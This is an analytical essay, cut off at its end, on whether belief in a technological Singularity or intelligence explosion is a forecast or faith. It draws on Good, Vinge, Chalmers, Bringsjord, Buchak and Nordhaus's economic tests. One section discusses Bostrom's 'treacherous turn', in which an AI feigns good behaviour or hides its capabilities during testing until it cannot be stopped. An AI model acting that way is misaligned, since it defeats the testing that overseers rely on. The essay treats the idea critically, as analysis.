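# Can belief in a technological Singularity be a genuine forecast?

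## What the Singularity claim says

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually artificial intelligence that improves itself, changes the world faster and further than people can foresee. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, when, as a colleague recalled, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology bringing humanity towards "some essential singularity". For decades it was discussed mostly in science fiction and among small circles of enthusiasts. It now appears in AI companies' research reports and in official letters to prime ministers, and some people expect the event within years. Whether their belief is a forecast or a kind of faith depends partly on what they are claiming, and the best-known writers on the subject made different claims.

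### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), an essay that later writers usually date to 1965. He began by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, meaning one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In today's terms it is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research produces better AI.

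Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularised the word Singularity. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he described a point where "our old models must be discarded" because greater-than-human intelligence had emerged. AI was only one of the ways he thought this could happen. Computer networks might "wake up", people might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building a mind from scratch. He thought nobody could imagine beforehand what would follow the Singularity, and in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he compared our position to that of a flatworm faced with opera.

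The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a period that accelerating technological change is leading up to. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that this acceleration follows a general law, with the rate of innovation doubling every decade and the power of information technology doubling about every year. Growth stays finite, but looks vertical to people who have not merged with their machines, as Kurzweil expects people to do. Because the growth curve is smooth, he thought he could use it to predict a date. According to a reconstruction by the research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he reached 2045 by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware and combining the result with a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt human society.

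Eliezer Yudkowsky, an advocate of Good's version, sorted these accounts into three schools on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) and pointed out that their modest forms support one another but their strong forms conflict. Anyone who extends today's curves to describe the year 2099 is predicting what Vinge held to be unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will follow the same curve after machines smarter than people take over the research, which Good's argument gives reason to doubt.

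The disagreement matters because different evidence bears on each version. If computer hardware stopped improving for ten years, that would seriously undermine Kurzweil's forecast but leave Good's argument mostly intact, since Good's argument is about who designs the machines, not the price of chips. If superhuman machines arrived and their effects were fairly easy to predict, Good would be right and Vinge wrong. Someone who switches to another meaning whenever the first runs into difficulty is no longer forecasting, because no evidence could prove them wrong.

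The intelligence explosion is a mechanism, and the Singularity is the outcome many people expect from it. If a shortage of chips stopped the explosion after a few rounds of improvement, the world might look much as it did before.

### Four claims inside one belief

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as numbered premises, so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. His premises climb from human-level AI to AI above that level and then far above it. The belief that people hold today centres more on AI research, and it comes apart in a similar way:

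1. Machines can match the human intellect.
2. Machines that did so would speed up AI research.
3. The speed-up would feed on itself and would not fade.
4. All this will happen by a given date.

Chalmers gives two main reasons for thinking that machines can match people. The first is that the brain is a biological machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build devices that use the same processes. Other philosophers, such as John Searle, doubt that a machine that behaved intelligently would have a mind at all. That question matters little here, because a machine with no inner life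 could still do AI research, and the results would be just as disruptive.

The claim about research speed can fail even if machines match people, because research needs more than thinking. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself* that it was "nonsense" to expect AIs to start producing better AIs by themselves. He said they would also have to improve their own training and hardware, and test the results exhaustively in the real world. This is a good objection to the idea that AI could improve itself without people or factories, but a weaker objection to the claim about research speed, because AI could speed up research just by making human researchers faster.

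The speed-up may not feed on itself enough to cause an explosion. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, k, is 0.5, a single improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2. If k is 0.9, the total is 10. For any k below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is finite, and the process dies down. Above 1, it keeps growing until it meets some physical limit or shortage. AI could therefore multiply the output of human research tenfold without setting off an explosion, so we would expect to see a large speed-up whether k settled at 0.9 or an explosion was on its way.

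The value of k also does not determine how long each round takes. Chalmers quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that gives a timetable. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that AIs as capable as people take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by the end of which there would have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers notes that physics forbids this, though he thinks the physical limits probably lie far above human ability. The argument is weakest in assuming that each doubling takes the same amount of thought and that nobody ever has to wait for anything slower than thought, such as the construction of a new chip factory.

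Forethought, in *three types of intelligence explosion*, accounts for such delays by separating three feedback loops, in which AI could improve its own software, the design of chips, or the production of chips. The software loop has the shortest delays and the production loop the longest, because new factories take so long to build. If better software alone could not sustain an explosion, better software and better chips together might. Evidence that the software loop was weakening would therefore count heavily against a sudden explosion but much less against a slow one.

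The last part of the claim is the date, which people argue about most and can give up most easily. Suppose a believer is 95% sure that machines can match people. If they can, she is 90% sure that they would speed up AI research. If both are true, she thinks it 50% likely that the speed-up would feed on itself, and given all three, 40% likely that this would happen by 2032. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 17% that all four are true. Then a war shuts the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips. She halves the last figure to 20%, which lowers the combined probability to about 9%. She has no reason to change her 95%, because losing the factories is not evidence about what machines can do in principle.

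She has reasoned well, but she could blame every disappointment on the date alone, and then three of her four claims would never be tested. Chalmers saw a related danger. He adds the words "absent defeaters" to his premises, where a defeater is a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban that keeps people or machines from using their abilities. He does not count everything that might prevent a Singularity as a defeater, since his conclusion would then be close to trivial.

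### Credences and timelines

The percentages in that example are credences. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. When forecasters talk about someone's timeline, they mean a whole set of credences, spread over the possible dates of some stated milestone. Here is an invented one for the first AI system that can do all the work of AI research without people:

| Period | Chance that it happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
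|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% |
| 2032 | 6% | 66% |
| 2033–2040 | 16% (2% a year) | 82% |
| After 2040, or never | 18% | |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened, falls in 2030. AI timelines are often lopsided like this because an event can only happen so soon but could be delayed indefinitely. Forecasters tend to quote medians, partly because they can't calculate an average date when there is some chance the event never happens.

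Confusing the two numbers leads people to misread forecasts. A forecaster with this timeline thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the event, but she also thinks there is a 72% chance that it won't have happened by the end of that year. A newspaper that reports "expert predicts 2028" makes her sound certain, and if the year passes without the event, critics will say she was wrong. That outcome would count somewhat against her forecast, since she gave the event a 28% chance of happening by then, but she never said it probably would.

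A timeline can also be much rougher than this. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but that his credence that it would arrive before 2100 was somewhere over one half. That puts his median between 2040 and 2100. He took the possibility of human-level AI seriously but rejected the dates that most advocates gave, such as Good's (by the end of the twentieth century) and Vinge's (between 2005 and 2030).

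### December 2026

AI now does a large and growing share of AI research, but full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work, has not occurred. Anthropic's Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development work on new models, meaning that it can do most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026). In February the share was below 1%, according to Inc. Russia (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian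 Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) knew of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies can use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. OpenAI applies it to any process by which AI accelerates the development of later AI, and in that sense it is already under way.

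The speed-up has thus begun before machines match people at everything, whereas Good's argument suggests it would come afterwards. It is still unclear whether the speed-up will reinforce itself.

At least one prominent advocate has described what it would look like if the Singularity failed to happen. In a 2007 talk, Vinge imagined a world in which nobody ever works out how to write the software. Human engineers still do the programming, huge automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it, and demand for better chips dries up because nobody can put them to use. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. Developments in programming have so far favored his view, as Sarma and colleagues note that several leading AI companies report that AI generates most of their new code. But the signs he named could have gone against him, and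 people who are certain that no Singularity will come should provide a similar list. Naming the signs is easier than accepting them, since a person can explain away each one as it arrives. The test for any believer is therefore whether they can say what would lower their belief, and whether they lower it when that happens.

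## Forecast or faith

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012) argued that people who expect the Singularity are fideists, meaning they believe on faith, without adequate argument or evidence. They examined the belief that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century, a deadline they considered very generous. They did not argue that the Singularity won't happen, and they compared believers to friends who hold a religious creed without proof but may still be right.

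Their argument has three premises:

1. The Singularity is weighty, unseen and temporally removed.
2. Anyone who believes in such an event on grounds other than faith needs either rationalist or empiricist support.
3. The Singularity has neither.

An event is weighty if rational people who knew it was coming would substantially change their beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it involves beings nobody has yet observed, and temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past and the immediate future. The main examples are Christian miracles such as the Resurrection, though the three authors do not consider the Singularity supernatural.

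To define support, they borrow a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A proposition can be certain, evident, beyond reasonable doubt, probable, or counterbalanced, meaning that a rational person wouldn't bet either way. Below these are four more grades, the lowest of which is "certainly false". "I exist" is certain. "There is a cup on my desk" is evident if you can see the cup. Rationalist support is a valid deductive argument whose premises are all at least probable. Empiricist support is direct perception of the event or the beings in question, perhaps with some deduction added. A fideist believes even though every argument for the belief has at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

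They apply this to Chalmers's version of Good's argument. They accept that the conclusion follows from the premises and focus on the first premise, that people will build human-level AI.

They argue that this premise isn't certain, because one can deny it without contradiction. If the human mind can compute things that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer) can, then AI that runs on ordinary computers will never match people. They think the same possibility leaves the premise open to reasonable doubt. They also didn't find it evident, since in 2012 a sharp toddler could easily outdo any computer in conversation, and no computer could take the mathematical definition of a function, even one simple enough for an introductory programming class, and write a program to compute it.

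As for "probable", the three authors thought human-level AI unlikely, because research on reasoning goes back to Aristotle and computers still couldn't program as well as a mediocre novice. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument" and added another. Believers say that machines will become more intelligent than people, so they ought to know what the difference consists in. Speed alone isn't enough, because we already know a method for playing perfect chess, and aliens who used it on very fast hardware wouldn't impress us much. The three authors searched the advocates' writings for a better account and found none.

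### Does "not certain" mean "held on faith"?

The Singularity belongs to the category of events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed, but so do many events that people forecast without any faith. For example, epidemiologists estimate how likely a pandemic is twenty years from now, caused by a virus that doesn't exist yet.

The second premise is too strict, because nobody can perceive a future event. Epidemiologists, for example, have to infer the next pandemic from past ones. Every forecast therefore has to qualify as a deduction from probable premises, but passing that test is a poor guide to how likely a conclusion is. Suppose an argument has three independent premises, each 60% likely. The argument passes, yet the chance that all three premises are true is only about 22%. Suppose instead that an event could come about in three independent ways, each 40% likely. An argument from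 any one of them fails, yet the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78%. A believer could take "at least one will succeed" as a single premise, but then the probability calculation would be what justifies the belief. This matters for the Singularity because Vinge thought there were several routes to it.

The standard also doesn't account for partial belief. Someone who gives the Singularity a 17% chance by 2032 doesn't believe that it will happen by then. She needs evidence that 17% is a better estimate than 2% or 60%, not a deductive proof.

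On the third premise, Bringsjord and colleagues check the grades of belief between "not certain" and "held on faith", but they check one of them too quickly. Being able to deny a claim without contradiction shows only that the claim isn't certain, and one can deny even that the sun will rise tomorrow without contradiction. To raise a reasonable doubt, they would need evidence that minds outcompute Turing machines, and for that they refer readers to their own earlier books and papers. A belief can be uncertain without being held on faith. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Yudkowsky gave Horgan two examples of claims that a person might hold with 99% confidence: that the supermarket has milk, and that people are causing global warming.

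So the charge of fideism rests on their view that human-level AI was not even probable, and much of their evidence for that view is out of date. Computers now hold fluent conversations and write working programs. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in an earlier summary of the argument, wrote that the toddler's superiority counted against the Singularity. If it did, the loss of that superiority has to count in favour. It may not count for much, since a machine that talks and programs well could still be worse than people at research. But since evidence can count for or against the claim, people can hold it for reasons other than faith.

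The complaint that nobody has explained the difference between human and superhuman intelligence is half right. Forecasters don't need a theory of intelligence. People could predict that a computer would beat the world chess champion without knowing how its play would differ from a grandmaster's, because everyone agreed on what counted as winning. There is no such agreement about superhuman intelligence, so anyone who predicts it has to name a result that others can check, such as an AI system doing a century's worth of research in a year.

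Bringsjord and colleagues might not accept such a result. They expected that computers would soon enough be able to coordinate every vehicle on the planet, and they had already decided that these machines would be "just fast processors". If sceptics are ready to dismiss any achievement as mere speed, evidence can no more change their view than it can change a fideist's.

### Vinge and Anissimov reply

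In a reply printed with the chapter, Vinge agreed that pure rationalism was useless for discussing the Singularity, and added that it isn't much use anywhere outside mathematics. Scientists combine reasoning with experiments designed to disprove as much as possible, as quickly as possible. People who study the future of technology can seldom run such experiments, so Vinge recommended that they write several scenarios and watch for signs of each, as he had done in 2007. He also offered a meaning for "superhuman". A computer that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which it has to convince judges that it is a person, would qualify if it were then run much faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected true superhumanity to involve more than speed. He also thought that 2012 computers could probably do the programming task that was supposedly beyond any machine.

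This answer is good because it replaces the demand for proof with a task a forecaster can do, but a planner with enough scenarios will always have one that fits. Watching for symptoms tests a belief only if the planner has said how likely each scenario is and is willing to lower some of those estimates.

Vinge didn't mind if some of the people building the technology were fideists. Without a little faith, he wrote, entrepreneurs would fail less often, but we would lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. He could well be right. Suppose twenty founders each have an independent 5% chance of success, and each is convinced of succeeding. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and everyone else may benefit. But each founder's estimate is still far too high, and a government deciding whether to prepare for their success shouldn't rely on it.

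Michael Anissimov, a writer on futurism, argued against the idea that minds can compute things Turing machines cannot. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. Most cognitive scientists think that intelligence consists of such procedures, even if fuzzy ones, so a suitable computer should be able to run them. He suspected that people who disagree start from a feeling that humans are special and look for arguments afterwards, much as people once insisted that an immaterial soul moves the body.

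This weakens the doubt that Bringsjord and colleagues raised, though Anissimov admits that not everyone in these fields agrees. It gives much less support to the belief they were criticising, because a computer could be capable of running a mind without anyone writing the program this century. The remark about feeling special, even if accurate, explains why some people hold a view but doesn't show that the view is wrong.

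### Apocalyptic religion

Critics who compare the Singularity to religion often run into the same problem. The most careful version of the comparison comes from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, who describes a movement that he calls Apocalyptic AI. Its leading figures are Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four beliefs that it shares in outline with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing:

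- The world divides into mind and body, or software and hardware.
- People are alienated from the world as it is, because biological minds learn slowly and then die.
- A glorious new world of computation will put this right.
- People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat evil and found a purified kingdom, where people live forever in angelic bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) points out that Moravec and Kurzweil even expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them in enough detail. They think evolution has settled the future in advance, as the ancient writers thought God had.

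The likeness to religion holds for Moravec's and Kurzweil's views, but much less for Good's argument. Someone can expect AI to take over AI research without having any opinion on uploading or resurrection.

Some writers go further and say that these technological hopes come from religious ones. Francis Heylighen made this claim about digital immortality when commenting on another chapter of the book in which Bringsjord and colleagues published. He thought it obvious that religion had directly inspired the hope, even among atheists, because belief in an afterlife is so widespread. Beth Singler sees a similar tension in communities that try to perfect human rationality, which openly deride religion but then return to its stories.

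Geraci leaves open whether the predictions are true. He is interested in how they affect public debate and robotics funding, and he thinks they matter "whether or not they are plausible". He is right to separate their influence from their truth. Cold War warnings that hundreds of cities could burn in a day sounded much like the Book of Revelation, even though the missiles that could do this existed.

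Origins do matter in a more limited way. If many people would believe in the Singularity whether or not it was coming, because the story is familiar and comforting, then their number is weak evidence for it. Geraci's comparison with Japan supports this suspicion. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories there first installed robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature within them. Japanese engineers were building the same kind of machine as Western engineers, but popular books about their work contained no promise of an apocalypse. It seems that Western writers didn't get the idea of a digital heaven from the machines alone. This is a reason to be wary of the parts of the story that look most like scripture, such as paradise and inevitability, but not to distrust a measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research.

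Religious prophets have predicted many dates for the end of the world, and all of those predictions have failed. This record is a reason to give any new prediction that sets a date for the transformation of everything a low probability before examining the evidence for it.

The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) argues instead that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is true misunderstands the nature of prophecy. On this view, prophecy is like science fiction: it truly represents what its creators think about human beings, whether or not it is accurate. This is a sensible way to read a novel, but Kurzweil gave a date, and people who plan their lives around that date need to know whether it is reliable.

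### If an AI can fake good behaviour

The legal scholar John Danaher made a narrower comparison, about how believers answer objections. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* begins with a common argument against the existence of God. Some suffering, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire, seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow it. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably". They say human minds are so limited that we have no reason to think we know all the goods there are or how they depend on suffering.

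This protects belief in God from the evidence, but it creates a moral problem. Danaher imagines that a sceptical theist walking in the woods finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. For all the theist knows, the child's suffering is necessary for some greater good. If we can't judge such things, it is hard to see how the theist can be sure that it is right to help.

Danaher finds the same move in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI could easily destroy humanity. Bostrom argues that we could not make such an AI safe by testing it in a sealed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. A dangerous AI would know this was the plan, so it would behave well, or pretend to be stupid, until it was too strong to stop, and then make what he calls a "treacherous turn". Here too, the believer appeals to a mind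 much greater than ours to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

If that is right, Danaher argues, we ought to be deeply suspicious of every AI, perhaps including those that already exist. He sees us as having two options. We can reject this result as absurd and trust careful testing, as we do with other technology, or we can accept it and shut down AI research altogether. He doesn't choose between them. He writes as a sympathetic critic and says that legitimate concerns about AI risk easily survive his argument. In a later summary published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, he dropped the suggestion that an existing AI might already be hiding its intelligence, because Kaj Sotala had pointed out that people know a lot about how those systems work.

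That concession shows a way out of the dilemma, because deception weakens evidence by degrees. Suppose we estimate a 20% chance that an AI is dangerous, and a safe AI would pass our test 99% of the time. If a dangerous AI could deceive us into passing it 90% of the time, a pass would lower our estimate only to about 18.5%. If it could do so only half the time, a pass would lower the estimate to about 11%. A pass is worthless as evidence of safety only if a dangerous AI is at least as likely to pass as a safe one. Engineers can try to prevent that by inspecting an AI's internal workings or by testing systems too weak to deceive anyone. Bostrom thought that a clever enough AI could get round inspection too, but researchers can investigate how clever it would have to be.

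The treacherous turn mostly concerns whether an AI is safe, and has almost no bearing on whether or when AI will speed up AI research. The exception is an AI that pretends to be less capable than it is. A believer could use that possibility to explain away years of disappointing test results, and no further test result would settle the matter. Even so, an intelligence explosion has to produce better AI at an increasing rate, so if no better AI appears, the explosion isn't happening, whatever abilities the machines may be hiding.

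### Faith as commitment

Vinge's entrepreneurs may need something like faith to keep going. The philosopher Lara Buchak's account of faith explains how they could have it without distorting their forecasts. In *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence* (2017), she treats faith as a commitment to act. A person who has faith in a claim takes a risk on it without first looking for more evidence, and keeps the commitment even if evidence against the claim turns up.

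In her example, Mary has to choose a business partner. She is 90% sure that her colleague Andy is honest, but investigators will soon report on whether he committed fraud. A partnership with Andy is worth 9 to her if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while a safer partner, Bob, is worth 7 either way. Andy is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8 by the usual calculation, so she should choose him. A guilty verdict would lower her confidence only to 83%, because she has known him for years and the verdict could be wrong. Andy would then be worth about 7.3, still more than Bob. The report couldn't change her decision, so she has no reason to wait for it.

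Buchak's own version of the case is more surprising because Mary dislikes risk and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. A guilty verdict would make her switch to Bob. Yet by Buchak's figures, choosing Andy now scores 7.1, waiting for the report scores 7.05 and choosing Bob scores 7. Mary does best to commit to Andy now, even if the report is free, because the report might wrongly lead her to give up a good partnership.

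I. J. Good, the statistician who also described the intelligence explosion, proved that people who simply maximise their average payoff can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, accepts that for such people this kind of faith makes sense only when gathering evidence or delaying the decision has a drawback. Only people who also care about risk in the way Mary does can have reason to turn down free evidence.

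Mary's credence follows the evidence. It starts at 90%, and a guilty verdict would lower it to 83% whether or not she had already committed herself. Buchak rejected the idea that faith means believing something more strongly than the evidence warrants. She also rejected the idea that it means starting from a probability of 100%, so that nothing could count against the claim. In *Lara Buchak replies* (2013), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, she wrote, "One shouldn't manufacture high credences when the evidence doesn't yield them".

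A founder can therefore rationally stake her company on an intelligence explosion by 2030 and refuse to reconsider every month. She makes a mistake if that commitment is her reason for telling the public that the explosion is 95% likely. Similarly, someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance can spend a career trying to prevent it without believing it will happen, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Buchak adds that people can have faith only in things they feel positively about, so someone who dreads the Singularity but still expects it doesn't have faith in it in her sense, though they could still be dogmatic about it.

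### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke devised an argument that seems to justify dogmatism, and Gilbert Harman discussed it in *Thought* (1973). Suppose that Ana knows that an intelligence explosion is coming. Since what she knows must be true, any evidence against it is misleading. Ana doesn't want to be misled, so she decides now to ignore whatever contrary evidence she meets later. Each step looks harmless, but together they ensure that she will never change her mind.

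Harman answered that people can lose knowledge when they learn more. Suppose AI systems take over most research at the leading companies, and for three years their successors improve no faster than before. Ana may then no longer have good enough reason to believe in the explosion. If so, she no longer knows that it is coming or that the disappointing results are misleading. Even if they are misleading and the explosion will begin in the fourth year, she can't dismiss them on the basis of knowledge she has lost.

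Sceptics can also hold their view regardless of the evidence. Someone who is certain that computers only shuffle symbols can go on indefinitely dismissing whatever computers learn to do as a trick.

People who think in probabilities can avoid the trap more easily. If Ana is 80% sure that the explosion is coming, she accepts a 20% chance that it isn't, so she can't assume that contrary evidence is misleading. If she is 100% sure, then under the standard rules of probability no evidence she considers possible can lower her confidence.

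She doesn't have to accept every piece of bad news, since tests can be faulty and companies can misreport their results. But she needs a reason to reject a result other than that it contradicts her, and it should be one she would also have applied to a result she liked. If she dismisses a test as too easy to game when AI does badly on it, she can't rely on the same test when AI does well.

### Conditions for a genuine forecast

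Whether a belief about the Singularity is a forecast depends less on its subject than on how the person holds it. It is a genuine forecast to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. It names an event and a date, so that people who disagree about it now could later agree on whether it came true. "Superintelligence is coming" fails this test. "By the end of 2030, an AI company will have developed a better model without any human researchers" comes much closer to passing, though someone would still have to define "better".
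2. The forecaster gives it a probability above 0% and below 100%. If the belief combines several claims, each has its own probability, so that the date can't take the blame for everything.
3. She says in advance what observations would lower her probability, and roughly how far.
4. When she makes those observations, she lowers it. She rejects unwelcome evidence only on grounds that she would also apply to welcome evidence.
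5. Her probability doesn't rise because she has committed herself to the claim, or because she wants or fears the outcome.

We can check the first three by reading what someone has written. For the other two, we usually need a record of what the person said over several years, including years when events went against the prediction.

The same conditions apply to people who are sure that no Singularity will come. Bringsjord and colleagues did fairly well on the third condition, since they named things computers couldn't do and treated those failures as evidence, although they never said how much a success would change their view. They did worse on the first, because they never described a machine they would accept as superintelligent.

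Meeting the conditions doesn't make a forecast accurate. An astrologer who gives a 70% chance of a stock market crash by March, and lowers it when March passes without one, is making a genuine forecast, though probably a bad one.

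## What would count as evidence against an intelligence explosion

Almost twenty years ago, Vinge listed the symptoms of a failed Singularity, which he called an "Age of Failed Dreams." We can now check several of them.

### Vinge's symptoms in 2026

One symptom was that creating software would remain a job for software engineers. In 2026 this is becoming less true. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*. People still direct the work, so the symptom hasn't disappeared.

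Vinge also expected ambitious software projects to fail more and more spectacularly, especially attempts at total automation. His example was air traffic control. Human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same place at once. The Indian Express notes that AI agents caused several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026, but these differ from the malfunctions Vinge described because the software worked alarmingly well and people failed to control it.

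Vinge expected falling demand for better chips to end Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, even if physics still allowed progress. Demand has plainly not dried up, since the AI industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure, according to CNA. Moore's law is in trouble for other reasons. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that many forecasters expected it to end this decade and that most of the rest thought it already had. The causes he gave were overheating, the cost of new factories, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. If chips stop improving for those reasons, that is a problem for Kurzweil's forecast, but it isn't the symptom Vinge described.

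We can learn less from Vinge's remaining symptoms of a world without a Singularity. In such a world, he thought, materials science would eventually stagnate, data storage would be among the last kinds of hardware to stop improving, and nanotechnology able to assemble almost anything would never arrive. No such nanotechnology exists in 2026, but hardly anyone would expect it yet, whether or not a Singularity is coming. Vinge chose 2040 as the year when baffled nerds in old people's homes would be asking where the Singularity was.

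The symptoms we can check therefore mostly count in Vinge's favour. But they aren't a hard test, because they describe only one way the Singularity could fail. If AI wrote nearly all software, companies bought every chip they could get, and AI research went twice as fast as it used to but never got any faster, none of Vinge's symptoms would appear, yet there would be no intelligence explosion. We have to measure growth to notice that kind of failure.

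### Economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what a Singularity would look like in national statistics. He used the term for a boundary beyond which better computers and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, whether that happens depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour.

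In a simplified example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour and capital and produces one unit of output. Labour stays fixed while capital increases a hundredfold. If capital is a good substitute for labour (an elasticity of substitution of 2), output rises to about 30 units. Another hundredfold increase raises it to about 2,550, and by then output is growing almost in proportion to capital. If capital is a poor substitute (an elasticity of ½), the first hundredfold increase raises output only to 1.98, and no amount of capital can raise it above 2, because there aren't enough workers. Capital owners' share of income starts at half in both cases. After the first hundredfold increase, it is 91% if capital is a good substitute and 1% if it is a poor one, which is why economists watch that share for signs of a Singularity.

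The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six indicators that Nordhaus proposed:

- Capital can readily replace labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- The owners of capital receive a rising share of income.
- The ratio of capital to output is rising, perhaps faster and faster.
- Computers, software and other information capital make up a rising share of all capital.
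- A rising amount of productivity growth escapes the standard accounts.

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was "not near". Five of his seven tests failed outright, and the other two pointed to a Singularity a century or more away.

Researchers at the Stanford lab now repeat the exercise every month with 12 indicators, including three of his. They dropped substitutability and unrecorded productivity because both are hard to measure. They dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. Companies might build a lot of machinery before output responds, which would raise the ratio, and later each machine might produce far more, which would lower it. They were right to drop it, because if a believer could claim support from either a rise or a fall, the indicator could never count against the belief.

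For each indicator, the researchers estimate how it would have varied after 2019 if it had merely fluctuated around its 2010 level. They call the evidence strong if the latest figure is higher than 95% of those simulated outcomes, and mild if it is higher than 80%. If it falls in the lowest 20%, they call the evidence contradictory. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
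| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in labour productivity; energy consumption; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain |
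| Contradictory | None |

The lab concluded overall that there was no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the 12 indicators fell in the strong or mild groups, where chance alone would put only two or three, but several of the indicators overlap, and both strong ratings went to upward trends that were already well established. By design, the method counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence, so an economy could receive those ratings just by continuing to change as it did before modern AI. The three indicators closest to what Nordhaus meant by a Singularity (growth in output and in the two kinds of productivity) showed no break.

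Believers can reply that economic data lag. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, so an intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories could be well under way before it affected national output. The July figures therefore don't prove that no explosion is coming. Few advocates predicted that economic growth would have taken off by mid-2026, so its failure to do so should barely lower their confidence that an explosion is coming.

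Even if other economic effects lag, interest rates should rise early, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them more interest. Rates were high in July, but not decisively outside their historical range. Investors could be wrong, and rates can rise for other reasons, such as government borrowing. A believer who appeals to lags also needs to say how long they last, because otherwise no economic figure could ever count against her view. If she expects AI to take over AI research in 2028 and output growth to double within five years of that, normal growth in 2034 would be evidence against it.

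### The growth equation

A simple equation describes the feedback more directly. Let I stand for how capable AI is, and dI/dt for how fast it is improving. Then

dI/dt = cI^p

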